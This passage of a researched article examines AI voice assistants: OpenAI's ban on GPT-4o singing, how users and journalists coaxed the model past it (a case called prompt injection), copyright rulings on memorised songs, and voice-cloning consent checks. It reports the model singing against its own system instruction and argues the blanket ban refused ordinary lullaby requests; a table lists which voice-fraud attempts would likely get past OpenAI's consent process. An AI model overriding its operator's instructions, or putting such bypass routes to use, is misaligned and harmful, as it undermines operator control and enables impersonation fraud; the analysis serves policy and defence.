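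A company worried about lawsuits might accept that tradeoff, but its users probably would not. The comparison also assumes that the ban works perfectly, and OpenAI's did not.

### The ban in use

OpenAI showed that the model could sing before it introduced the ban. During the GPT-4o demonstration in May 2024, its staff asked the assistant to finish a bedtime story in a singing voice, The Verge reported. Clips from early users of the alpha version included a blues-style "Happy Birthday", according to a later Verge article. On 8 August, OpenAI disclosed the instruction not to sing, but it is unclear whether the instruction was in place when the alpha users made their recordings.

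OpenAI had described the instruction as a measure for the limited alpha, but it was still in place when Advanced Voice Mode reached paying subscribers in late September. Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reports that ChatGPT answered a request for a lullaby with "I can't sing or hum" and a request to sing an opera or a rhyme with "I can't produce music."

The same reviewer easily got the model to tell a dramatic story with whispers, laughter and growling. According to Ars Technica, the instructions also ruled out sound effects. The model seems either to have followed that rule less strictly or not to have treated growling as a sound effect.

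Two days after the September release began, a software architect named AJ Smith posted a video of himself playing guitar and singing the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby" while the assistant occasionally joined in. Ars Technica described the assistant's voice as a little quavery and not quite in tune. The assistant came close to the real melody on the opening line, then seemed to guess at the tune while reciting the lyrics. Smith said he hadn't asked it to sing along. Ars Technica's journalists also coaxed it into singing "Happy Birthday" with a perfect melody.

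"Eleanor Rigby" dates from 1966 and is still under copyright, so the controls were meant to prevent duets like this one. Instead of refusing, the model sang despite its instruction not to, and no filter cut it off. The text filter may have needed more words than the assistant sang at a time, and the unsteady singing may have sounded too much like speech for the music detector. OpenAI may also have changed or switched off a filter after August. A video and a journalist's test show that the ban could fail in ordinary use, but not how often it did.

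Ars Technica called the duet a form of prompt injection because the user's input led the model to act against its system instructions. A simpler explanation is that the model predicts the next token, and when the recent audio is mostly a song, the most likely continuation is more of the song. A single sentence in the system message has to outweigh that. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o's safety behaviour less reliable. A guitar and a second singer could have had a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

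### Arguments over the ban

When OpenAI disclosed the ban, Willison wrote that he was "really sad about this". He understood the ban as a way to keep the model from replicating copyrighted audio in its training data. The review *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Is Great, but I Feel Cheated* complained that OpenAI had demonstrated singing but seemed to have no intention of adding it.

Refusing to sing rules out some uses that matter more than entertainment. Language teachers use songs to teach pronunciation, and speech therapists use singing with some people who have lost their speech after a stroke. Most of this teaching and therapy works just as well with traditional or newly written songs, which a rule against reproducing copyrighted songs would allow.

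OpenAI had good reasons to ban singing during the limited alpha. It was about to release a model trained on audio from the web, and it had published no evidence that a narrower filter worked. In a live conversation, nobody can review a song before the user hears it. A developer can lift a ban once it has better controls, but it can't recall songs the model has already performed. These reasons became weaker once OpenAI extended the ban to all paying subscribers, because the model then refused more requests for lullabies, while users could still coax it into singing. The ban also didn't stop the model from reciting lyrics.

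### Changes since 2024

In a June 2025 release note, which Devicebase (2025) reproduced, OpenAI acknowledged that Advanced Voice Mode still had rare hallucinations, "resulting in unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Voice just got a huge upgrade* also reported the fault.

These sounds probably came from the training data. Speech recordings from the web often include music and advertisements, so a model trained to continue them also learns that music may start under a voice. Training the model to refuse requests for music can't prevent this because the user hasn't made one, and a text filter can't detect background music without lyrics. Only the music detector could catch it. Users still heard the music, which suggests that the detector missed it or was no longer running. OpenAI said it was working on a solution but did not say whether any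 of the sounds matched an existing recording.

OpenAI's public documents don't make clear whether the ban on singing still applies. The company did not mention singing when it announced GPT-Live in July 2026. The entries for GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1.1 in its *ChatGPT release notes* cover turn-taking, accents and new voices, but not music. *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page from late October 2026, says users can ask for a different tone, pace or style, but doesn't say whether that includes singing.

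The safety report on GPT-Live doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI published test results for eight categories, such as self-harm, hate and personal data, none of which concerns music or copyright. The red-teaming topics it named also include neither, though copyright was one of the topics for GPT-4o's testers. OpenAI may have tested singing without publishing the results.

GPT-Live has more ways to handle a song than GPT-4o's filters, which blocked the output. Its safety system checks the conversation as it happens and can steer the answer, interrupt it or play a spoken message. It ends the call only in higher-risk cases. If OpenAI applied this system to music, the assistant could stop partway through a copyrighted chorus and offer to describe the song instead.

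The answer may also depend on which version of ChatGPT Voice the user has. As of October 2026, the settings could offer Live, Advanced and Standard. Standard transcribes the user's speech before it generates a reply, as a cascade does. A text-to-speech program built for ordinary reading can recite lyrics but is unlikely to sing them, so Standard needs a text filter far more than a music detector.

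Gemini Live had the same limitation in 2024. Beebom's reviewer found that it couldn't count faster on request because it only read out generated text through a text-to-speech engine. An assistant with that design can hardly sing, regardless of its rules. Google has since developed Gemini models that generate audio directly, so the 2024 test doesn't show what Gemini Live can do now. In February 2025, Amazon announced that its Alexa+ assistant would create songs through Suno, a separate music generator.

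### Matching output against existing recordings

Google allows music in another part of Gemini. When it added its music generator Lyria 3 to the Gemini app in February 2026, it said that filters compare the output with existing content. If a prompt names an artist, Gemini is supposed to treat the name only as broad inspiration for the style or mood. Google acknowledged that this approach might not be foolproof and invited people to report output that violates their rights.

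Google gave no technical details, but song-recognition services such as Shazam show how a program can match recordings. It works in four steps:

1. The program finds the loudest frequencies at each moment of a recording.
2. It pairs nearby peaks and stores the two frequencies and the time between them as a code.
3. It computes the same kind of codes for the new audio and looks them up in its database.
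4. It reports a match if many codes agree and occur in the same order with the same spacing.

This method can recognise a recording even in a noisy room, but a new performance of the same song has different peaks. It would therefore miss an assistant singing a pop chorus in its preset voice. To catch that, a program has to compare the melodies.

Melody matching usually compares the steps between notes, because a tune stays the same tune when a singer starts higher or lower. "Happy Birthday" can start G, G, A, G, C, B or D, D, E, D, G, F♯. In both cases the steps in semitones are 0, +2, −2, +5 and −1, so a program that compares steps treats the two versions as identical.

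Short melodies often match unrelated songs by chance. Suppose each step from one note to the next is equally likely to be any of 10 sizes, and the database holds 10 million songs with 100 possible starting points each. A sequence of five steps would match about 10,000 places by chance (10⁹ / 10⁵), while a sequence of 12 would match an average of 0.001. Twelve steps require 13 notes, which last six and a half seconds at two notes a second. Real melodies use mostly small steps and repeat common patterns, so a reliable match would need an even longer passage.

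For the bedtime requests, matching would allow the rabbit tune, which a ban would block. Melody matching would stop the sung chorus and the hummed version, but blocking the recited lyrics would still require a text filter. The lullaby might cause a false alarm if the database contains a modern recording of it. A match shows only that two melodies are alike, so the developer has to record separately which compositions are free to use. Unlike a ban, which covers every song, matching also can't detect a copy of a song missing from the database.

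Part of Google's advantage is that a music generator delivers a finished track, which a filter can check in full before the user hears any of it. A full-duplex assistant would have sung six and a half seconds of a protected melody before the program had enough notes to match, unless the developer delayed the audio by that much.

A voice assistant could avoid the delay by sending song requests to a separate generator, much as GPT-Live hands off difficult questions, and playing the finished track after the check. The parent would get the rabbit tune a little later, and the developer could still block the conversational model from singing.

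## Whether audio models reproduce protected songs, and what courts have decided

How much a voice assistant needs music filters depends partly on how much music its model has memorised. A model has memorised a passage if training on it lets the model reproduce it exactly or recognisably. Researchers can check a text model by searching its training data for the exact words of an answer. Songs are harder to check because a model can copy the recording, the melody, the lyrics or only the singer's sound, and a test for one of these can miss the others.

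### How to test for a copy

The nearest equivalent to a text search is an exact token match, which looks for runs of audio tokens that also occur in the training data. It is unreliable because the same sound doesn't always produce the same tokens. Défossez and colleagues turned Moshi's tokens into sound and encoded the sound again. The first code of each frame stayed the same 76.6% of the time, and the eighth only 30.3%. When they shifted the audio by 40 milliseconds, half a frame, these rates fell to 48.3% and 15.0%. If the changes were independent, a run of 12 first codes, about a second of audio, would stay the same only 4% of the time even without the shift (0.766¹²). A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of copying, but copied audio can easily fail to produce one.

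An audio fingerprint, the method behind Shazam, tolerates these small differences but misses new performances of the same song.

For those, a researcher can compare melodies. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a paper on generating music as written notes, defines the similarity of two melodies as

Similarity = 1 − WER(A, B)

where A and B are the melodies written as strings of symbols. WER is the word error rate, a measure borrowed from speech recognition. It counts the symbols that have to be replaced, deleted or inserted to turn one string into the other, and divides by the length of the reference string. If each symbol is a note and a generated tune differs from a 20-note original in three notes, the error rate is 0.15 and the similarity 0.85.

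A simple tune may closely match many songs by chance, so the paper also compares the distances to the closest and second-closest training melodies. Distances of 0.15 and 0.70 would suggest that the model copied one particular song, while 0.15 and 0.18 would suggest a common pattern. But if the training data contains both a song and a cover of it, a copy of that song is close to both and looks like a common pattern. This is a serious weakness because models are most likely to memorise the songs that occur most often.

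Researchers can measure copied lyrics by word overlap, for example the share of five-word sequences in the output that also appear in the song. A 50-word output has 46 such sequences, so if 40 of them appear in the lyrics, the overlap is 87%. If the output matches only the singer's voice, word overlap won't detect it, and researchers have to compare speaker embeddings instead.

### Moshi's regurgitation test

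Défossez and colleagues tested whether Moshi regurgitates, or repeats, passages from its training data. They searched the whole training set for segments that occurred many times and chose the most frequent one that was long enough and easy to detect from both its words and its sound. The segment lasted 16 seconds. They generated up to 100,000 samples from each version of the model and counted exact copies of the segment. Searching transcripts found more copies than matching audio did, so they searched transcripts first and checked the results by hand. In some tests, they gave the model the first three seconds of the segment to continue.

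The table shows how often the segment appeared at a temperature of 0.8.

| Version of the model | No prompt | First three seconds as prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on the raw data | 0.19% | 98.4% |
| Pre-trained without the frequent segments | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned for conversation | 0% | 0% |

The raw model produced this one segment about once in 530 samples when given no prompt, and almost every time when given the opening. A user who sings the first line of a well-known song gives a voice assistant the same kind of prompt.

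Removing the frequent segments from the training data was very effective. There were no copies in 100,000 samples, so the true rate of copying is unlikely to be above 0.003%.

The evidence that fine-tuning reduces copying is weaker for unprompted samples than for prompted ones, because Défossez and colleagues report only 1,000 generations for the conversational model. If fine-tuning had no effect and the copying rate stayed at 0.19%, 1,000 unprompted samples would still contain no copies about 15% of the time. With a prompt, the fall from 98.4% to zero is too large to be chance. But the researchers warn that further training could override the effect of fine-tuning, so it isn't a reliable safeguard on its own.

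The test covered one spoken passage, chosen because it was frequent. It doesn't measure how often Moshi repeats passages that occur only a few times, and it would not count a song Moshi sang in its own voice with slightly different words.

### Studies of music generators

Few developers of music generators measure memorisation, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). *Stable Audio Open* (2024), which describes an open model that generates clips of up to 47 seconds from text, does include such a test. The developers prompted the model with descriptions of recordings that were repeated in the training data, and with 11,000 random prompts from the training set. They used embeddings from a network called LAION-CLAP to find the 50 outputs closest to the training data, listened to them, and found no copies.

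This is reassuring only if the embeddings put any copies among those 50. The tutorial cites research in which comparing spectrograms, which show how loud each frequency is over time, detected memorisation more reliably than comparing embeddings. The research also found more memorisation with smaller training sets.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) tested a model that generates stems, the separate instrument and voice tracks of a song. The model records whose music went into each output, and the study checked whether it also copied music from people the record didn't name. The researchers searched the training set for matches to each generated stem, and listeners judged the closest ones. The study counted a match in both composition and timbre as a reproduced recording, and a match in composition alone as a separate type of copying.

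Some of the tests gave the model the exact inputs that had accompanied a track in training, to make copying as likely as possible. The researchers found one copy in these tests, a reproduced recording, whose rights holder the record didn't name. They found none in the tests with held-out inputs. These counts leave out any copies whose rights holders the record did name.

However, *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) reports that song generators, including commercial ones, have reproduced existing songs despite filters on the lyrics that users enter.

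Developers can also try to prevent copying during generation. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a method that steers the output away from memorised content. The method is designed for diffusion models, which start from noise and refine a whole clip in steps, so it would need adapting for a speech model that generates one token at a time.

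### How far the results apply to speech models

Developers train music generators on songs, and users ask them for songs. Speech models train mostly on talk that includes some incidental music, so they have probably memorised far fewer melodies. But a hit may still occur hundreds of times in web audio, as background music in videos or in people's own performances, and the Moshi test shows that a model can reproduce audio repeated in its training data. The "Eleanor Rigby" duet with Advanced Voice Mode is consistent with limited memorisation, since only the opening line was close to the real tune. OpenAI has published no memorisation test of GPT-4o's or GPT-Live's audio, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

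Lyrics are different because a speech model can learn them from text. GPT-4o, which handles both text and speech, was one of the two models in the first major European court case on memorised lyrics.

### Composition, recording and voice

The tests correspond roughly to different legal rights:

| What the output copies | Suitable test | Right it may infringe |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded sounds | Token match or audio fingerprint | Copyright in the recording, and usually in the composition |
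| The melody | Melody similarity | Copyright in the composition |
| The lyrics | Word overlap | Copyright in the lyrics |
| Only the singer's sound | Speaker embedding | Generally no copyright, but possibly a right in the voice |

Songwriters and their publishers usually own the rights in melodies and lyrics, while record companies usually own the recordings. US copyright law lets anyone imitate a recording, however closely, if they don't reuse its actual sounds, though they may still need permission to use the composition. It is unclear how this rule applies to a model that learned from the original sounds and then generates nearly identical ones.

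Copyright generally doesn't cover a singer's voice, but other laws protect it in some places. In November 2026, Elvis Presley's rights holders sued the music generator Suno under both kinds of law. According to Fox Rothschild's *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the holder of Presley's publicity rights relies on a Tennessee law against unauthorised voice copying, and the owners of 859 compositions rely on copyright. Suno denies the claims and told the Los Angeles Times that it doesn't allow prompts naming specific artists or songs (*Elvis rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue Suno, testing the ELVIS Act*, 2026). In another case that month, Suno argued that US copyright law doesn't protect a musician's style (Adlin, *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles*, 2026).

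### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word when asked simple questions such as what a song's lyrics were.

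OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns rather than texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. It also relied on the European copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* adds the more technical argument that the model only computes probabilities, and a separate, partly random step selects the words.

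In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA against OpenAI. It held that a work can be copied in the form of numerical probabilities, so a model contains a reproduction of song lyrics if a simple question can retrieve them. GEMA didn't have to show which of the model's numbers contained the lyrics. The court found that ChatGPT's answers also infringed copyright, and that small errors didn't matter because the songs remained recognisable. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers because OpenAI controlled how the system worked.

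The randomness OpenAI cites in its argument makes little difference when the model has memorised a text. If each word of a lyric has a 99.9% probability of coming next, the model will reproduce 100 words in a row about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), even though it draws each word at random.

The ruling concerned lyrics that could still be retrieved after training, so it doesn't settle whether training on lyrics would infringe copyright if the finished model couldn't reproduce them.

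OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the decision isn't final. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the ruling is based on a misunderstanding of how AI models work, because the models don't keep copies of training data that anyone can simply call up.

### GEMA v Suno

On 31 July 2026, the same chamber of the Munich court ruled on melodies in a case GEMA had brought against Suno over six musical works, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". The lyrics were not at issue. According to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, which reproduces the court's statement, GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, its title and the desired style, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno's versions 3.5 and 4 then produced songs in which the court recognised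 the originals.

Suno argued that GEMA's complex, repeatedly refined prompts had produced the similarities, but the court considered the prompts simple and open-ended. It found the works too long and complex for the similarities to be due to chance, and concluded that the models contained the works.

GEMA's method produced good evidence of memorisation, since lyrics limit the rhythm of a tune but don't determine its pitches. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive a copied melody, because few of them enter the full lyrics and title of an existing song.

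The court found infringement at each stage:

- **Training:** Suno had copied the songs from YouTube in the United States, bypassing a technical protection against downloads. The court applied US law to this copying and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.
- **The model:** Versions stored on servers in Germany contained reproductions of the songs, and the exception for text and data mining didn't cover them.
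- **The service:** Offering the model to the public was itself an infringement.
- **The output:** The generated songs infringed copyright, and Suno was responsible for them, not the user.

The Munich court's decision on training depended partly on what Suno's model generated. Two US courts had accepted fair use as a defense for training text models on books, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Munich judges considered those cases different because little or none of the training material had reached users, while Suno's model had generated songs substantially similar to the originals. Their reasoning could therefore allow a different result if a model's output doesn't resemble the works it trained on.

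According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still contain a copy. The comparison works for songs the model can reproduce, but it is little help in deciding whether the model contains copies of the many other songs in its training data. England's High Court took a different approach in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025), a case about an image generator. It held that a model that doesn't store its training images isn't an infringing copy of them.

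The court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and pay damages, but has not yet set the amount. The ruling isn't final, and Suno has said it intends to appeal, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*.

### The record companies against Suno and Udio

In June 2024, the three major record companies sued Suno and its rival Udio in the United States for copying recordings. Some of them have since settled and signed licensing deals:

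| Company | Case against Suno | Case against Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Continuing | Settled in October 2025 |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 | Settled in November 2025 |
| Sony | Continuing | Continuing |

Although the settlements don't decide any legal question, they show that at least some of the companies will license their music for this use. That could weaken a fair-use defence, because US courts consider how unlicensed copying affects the market for the work.

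The main open question is whether training on recordings without a licence is fair use. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, Suno has admitted training on tens of millions of recordings, presumably including the companies' own. The companies used Audible Magic, an audio-fingerprinting service, to find their recordings in Suno's training data. The matches show which recordings Suno copied for training, but not that its model can reproduce any of them.

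The original complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings. Universal and Sony tried to add about 61,000 more, but the judge said those belonged in a separate case. In September 2026, the companies filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors reported in *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, damages could in theory reach about $9 billion. The new suit also targets Suno's latest models. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the companies argue Suno found a roundabout way to train its v6 models on unlicensed music.

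On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) describes that ruling as still pending.

Sony's case against Udio covers 333 recordings. In June 2026, the judge refused to let Sony add 30,442 more, saying the company could pursue them in another lawsuit. Sony has since filed one, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The court hasn't decided whether Udio's training was fair use.

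Even if Suno or Udio won in court on training, it wouldn't necessarily be lawful for their models to reproduce a song. Independent musicians are challenging what Suno produces more directly. In August 2026, a Massachusetts judge let them proceed with a claim that Suno created unauthorised derivative works, meaning new works based on theirs (Moreno, 2026, *Suno Loses Bid To Dismiss Artists' AI Copyright Claims*). The judge did not decide whether Suno had infringed their rights.

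### What a singing speech model would have to avoid

If the Munich rulings stand, a voice assistant in Germany would need a licence to recite the protected lyrics of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" or sing its melody on request. This would apply even if the assistant used a preset voice or got a few notes or words wrong, as long as the song remained recognisable. The developer could not blame a user who had merely named the song.

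Filters and refusals can prevent such output, but they don't remove the song from the model. On the Munich court's reasoning, a model stored in Germany already infringes copyright if the song can be retrieved from it. A developer would therefore need either a licence or a model that hasn't memorised the song. Removing frequent segments from the training data, as Moshi's developers did, is the best-tested way to prevent memorisation of audio, though the evidence covers only one segment. The developer would also have to remove copies of the lyrics from the text data. GEMA proved memorisation by comparing output with the originals, so a filter that never failed would make it much harder for an outsider to prove that the model contained the song.

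The rulings are less clear about a user who sings a new song and asks the assistant to sing it back, which the model can do without having memorised the song. GEMA's prompts contained no melody, and the court held Suno responsible because its models had determined the content of the output. When the user supplies that content, the developer has a stronger argument against liability, although the assistant would still be performing a protected song.

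Even a traditional lullaby could cause an infringement if the model replayed a modern recording of it or copied a protected arrangement.

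## Copying a voice with consent, and models without that check

### From preset voices to approved copies

In June 2024, OpenAI said it would restrict GPT-4o's speech to preset voices from professional actors. A few partners were already cloning voices with Voice Engine, OpenAI's separate text-to-speech program. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explains that these partners needed the original speaker's explicit, informed consent and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI argued that any broad release should include a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice.

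Salama (2025) announced broader access to custom voices for OpenAI's business customers in *Updates for developers building with voice*. By October 2026, developers could create a voice for GPT-Live from a recording or a written description, and only the recording required proof of consent.

The model must still keep to the selected voice. But customers can now add custom voices, so the protection of real people depends on what OpenAI requires before it accepts one. A voice output classifier could compare the model's output with the customer's sample, just as it can with a preset voice, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it runs one on custom voices.

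### OpenAI's consent process

To create a voice from a recording, a company goes through five steps:

1. It applies through OpenAI's sales team, which gives access only to eligible customers.
2. The speaker reads a fixed sentence aloud, declaring that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from the wording.
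3. The company uploads a separate sample of the speaker, at most 60 seconds long.
4. OpenAI compares the two recordings and rejects the request if the speakers don't match.
5. The company receives an identifier for the new voice. It can create at most 20 voices from recordings.

A fraudster might want to phone a company's accounts department in the voice of its finance director, who has given several podcast interviews. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) cites criminals who used synthetic copies of executives' voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. The table shows how OpenAI's process would probably handle different attempts.

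| Attempt | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Open an ordinary developer account and upload a podcast clip | Fails, because the account has no access to custom voices |
| Use an approved customer's account and upload only the clip | Fails, because there is no consent recording |
| Read the sentence in the fraudster's own voice and upload the clip as the sample | Fails, because the speakers don't match |
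| Clone the director's voice with another program and have it read the sentence | Succeeds, unless OpenAI detects synthetic speech |
| Trick the director into reading the sentence, for example as a microphone test | Succeeds |
| Upload a consent recording that the director once made for a different company | Probably succeeds, because the sentence doesn't name the customer |

The last three attempts all require access to an approved account, so the sales process is the strongest barrier for most fraudsters. It does not stop a dishonest employee of an approved customer or someone who has stolen that customer's access key.

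The speaker comparison should be fairly accurate. The English consent sentence takes about seven seconds to read, and the strong conventional system that Kang and colleagues tested had an error rate of about 1% on full recordings. But even a perfect comparison would show only that both recordings contain the same voice. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe any check of the speaker's identity or any check for synthetic speech in the consent recording.

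The limit on sample length does little to prevent fraud. OpenAI's *Text to speech* still listed the limit as 30 seconds in August 2026. Jin and colleagues found that most of the gain in similarity comes within the first 8 to 12 seconds, so doubling the limit would hardly help a fraudster. The cap of 20 voices would stop a customer from running a mass cloning service through its account, but the fraud against the finance director requires only one voice.

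OpenAI can limit the damage after a fraud by revoking the voice so that it stops working. Its no-data-retention option does not cover voice creation, so investigators may be able to trace the voice to the account that created it.

### Voices from a description

The other method, prompt-to-voice, is open to all customers of OpenAI's programming interface. A developer describes a voice, such as a calm adult voice with an American accent and a mid-range pitch, and the system generates it without requiring a recording or a consent statement. These voices work only with GPT-Live. They are free to create, and each organisation can have up to 100.

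OpenAI tells developers not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character, and it doesn't allow children's voices. A filter could catch many of the names, but a description can produce a voice close to a real person's without naming anyone. Using the procedure OpenAI recommends for refining a legitimate voice, a developer could describe a film star's accent, pitch, rasp and pace, listen to the result and adjust one quality at a time until it sounded like the star.

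A rough calculation suggests that a description of a voice can't single out one person. OpenAI's guide lists nine qualities that developers can describe, such as accent, pitch and texture. If each had five recognisable levels, there would be 5⁹, or about two million, combinations. If six billion adults were spread evenly across them, about 3,000 people would share each combination. These assumptions are invented, but under them almost any generated voice would have the same general qualities as thousands of real ones.

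Someone who wants a particular voice can also generate many candidates and keep the closest. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of producing a voice that a speaker-verification program accepts as the target's, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true chance per attempt could be far lower, and OpenAI has published no test of it. A fraudster may not need such a close match, because an accounts clerk expecting a call from the finance director could accept a rough imitation.

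OpenAI warns that the voices "aren't guaranteed to be unique" and that other customers may generate similar ones. This matters most to a company that wants an exclusive voice for its brand. A voice can also resemble an actor's by accident, and the developer may not notice.

Beyond the ban on names, OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, prohibit using prompt-to-voice to reproduce any person's voice without express consent and all necessary rights, even if the description doesn't name the person. The terms also exclude the feature from OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal claims against its customers, so a customer can't rely on that promise if an actor sues over a resemblance.

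OpenAI can enforce these contractual rules only after somebody notices a violation. An automatic comparison with a list of prominent voices, which OpenAI recommended in 2024, could stop some imitations before anyone used them. It would protect film stars better than finance directors, because a company can't list everybody. OpenAI's guide to custom voices doesn't mention such a check.

### How other companies check consent

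Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* uses almost the same consent sentence as OpenAI, with Google's name in place of OpenAI's. A fixed sentence is easy to check automatically, but anyone who obtains a recording of it can reuse the recording.

Microsoft reduces this risk by having the speaker state their name and the name of the company that will use the voice. The customer also types in both names, which must match the recording. Another company therefore can't use the same recording unless a fraudster edits it. Microsoft also restricts access, and its *How to customize Voice Live input and output* tells developers to apply before using custom voices in live conversations.

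Speechify introduced a stronger consent check for voice cloning in September 2026. *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the company's programming interface now issues a new phrase for each request. The phrase expires quickly and works only once. Speechify transcribes the speaker's recording, then checks that the transcript matches the phrase and that the speaker is the person in the voice sample. Previously, a developer only had to enter the speaker's name and email address.

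ElevenLabs checks consent differently for its two kinds of voice clone. Limebear explains in *Voice cloning API*, an article on its website, that a professional clone requires the speaker to record a specific statement, while an instant clone only requires the user to declare that they have consent. ElevenLabs accepts as little as 10 seconds of audio for an instant clone, which is ready within seconds. This speed makes instant clones better suited to impersonation, even though their consent check is weaker.

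| Service | Proof of consent | Protection against reuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voice from a recording | Fixed sentence | None in the wording |
| Microsoft, personal voice | Statement naming the speaker and the company | Tied to one company |
| Speechify, programming interface | New phrase for each request | Works only once |
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | User's own declaration | No recording to reuse |

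A fresh phrase prevents a fraudster from using old recordings, but they could still clone the target's voice with another program and use it to generate the phrase. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* acknowledges this weakness in its own design for a consent check and recommends recording directly from a microphone instead of accepting uploaded files. That makes the attack less convenient, although a fraudster could still play the cloned speech through a loudspeaker.

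### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or similar declaration that the researchers had the right to clone the voice.

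Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better safeguards than the other four companies. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports considered this easy to bypass. NBC Miami reported that five of the six products had safeguards that were easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says that four failed to take basic steps. The counts probably differ because Descript had a basic check that didn't work well.

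The test shows that these products would clone a voice without the speaker's involvement. It covered only six products and used one employee's voice, so it can't show how often people misuse them, and its results describe the products as they were in early 2025. Consumer Reports called for a technical check of consent, and Speechify has since added one to its API. ElevenLabs still accepts a declaration of consent for instant clones.

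A later test suggests that a consent step can exist without checking anything. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026), which UCLA law students prepared, alleged that Speechify asked users to read a script but accepted any words they said. Users could instead upload an audio file. The testers report that they cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat a message from a 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary.

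These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Less than two months later, Speechify announced its new check and described cloning without checking consent as a safety liability. The check applies to developers who use the programming interface, but the complaint concerned the products on Speechify's website. It may therefore not fix the fault the testers reported. The change also did not affect existing clones, so anyone who had already copied a voice without permission could keep using it.

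### Open-weight models

All of these checks depend on a company that runs the model and can refuse a request. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network for anyone to download, so the person running it decides which checks to apply.

The 18 open-source systems that Jin and colleagues tested take a text and a recording and generate speech of that text in the recorded speaker's voice. A developer can distribute such a model with a consent check, but the check is usually code that runs before the model, so a user who can edit the code can delete it. The user can also delete code that adds a watermark after the model generates the speech. Some conversational models, including PersonaPlex, also take a voice sample, so the problem extends beyond programs that read text aloud.

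Jin and colleagues also gave the models scripts from fraudulent robocalls. The models made somewhat more word errors than with ordinary sentences, but fewer than with badly formatted text. A language model that judged the emotion in their speech rated them worse at conveying the urgency or fear in the scam scripts, which could make a fraudulent call less convincing. But this is a limit on the models' acting ability, and later models will probably improve.

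Open-weight models also weaken the consent checks on commercial services, because a fraudster can use one to generate the consent recording. A fraudster who has a good open-weight clone may not even need the commercial service. Consent checks are still useful against people who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves, and against people who would clone an ex-partner or a colleague on impulse if they only had to tick a box.

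Speakers can try to protect their recordings before publishing them. Several programs add faint noise meant to disrupt voice cloning while leaving the speech sounding natural. Jin and colleagues found that such noise substantially reduced the quality of clones. But the noise can't protect recordings that are already public, and an impersonator may be able to remove it with ordinary noise-reduction software. The benchmark also includes this countermeasure.

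### Watermarks

A watermark makes it possible to identify generated speech after someone has used it. The generating system adds a pattern too faint to hear, and a detector later looks for that pattern. In a classic version of the technique, the pattern is a secret sequence of values w₁ to wₙ, each either +1 or −1. The system multiplies it by a small strength a and adds it to the audio. The detector then computes

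D = (1/n) × Σ yᵢwᵢ

where y₁ to yₙ are the measurements in the recording under test. Without the watermark, positive and negative products cancel out and D is close to zero. With it, D is close to a. If the measurements are independent and typically vary by σ, chance variation in D is about σ/√n, so the watermark stands out by a factor of a√n/σ.

If the watermark has 1% of the speech's strength, at 24,000 measurements a second this factor is about 1.5 after one second and 4.9 after ten, so longer recordings are much easier to check. This calculation is a simplification, because neighbouring measurements in real speech are related and modern systems use neural networks to place and detect the pattern.

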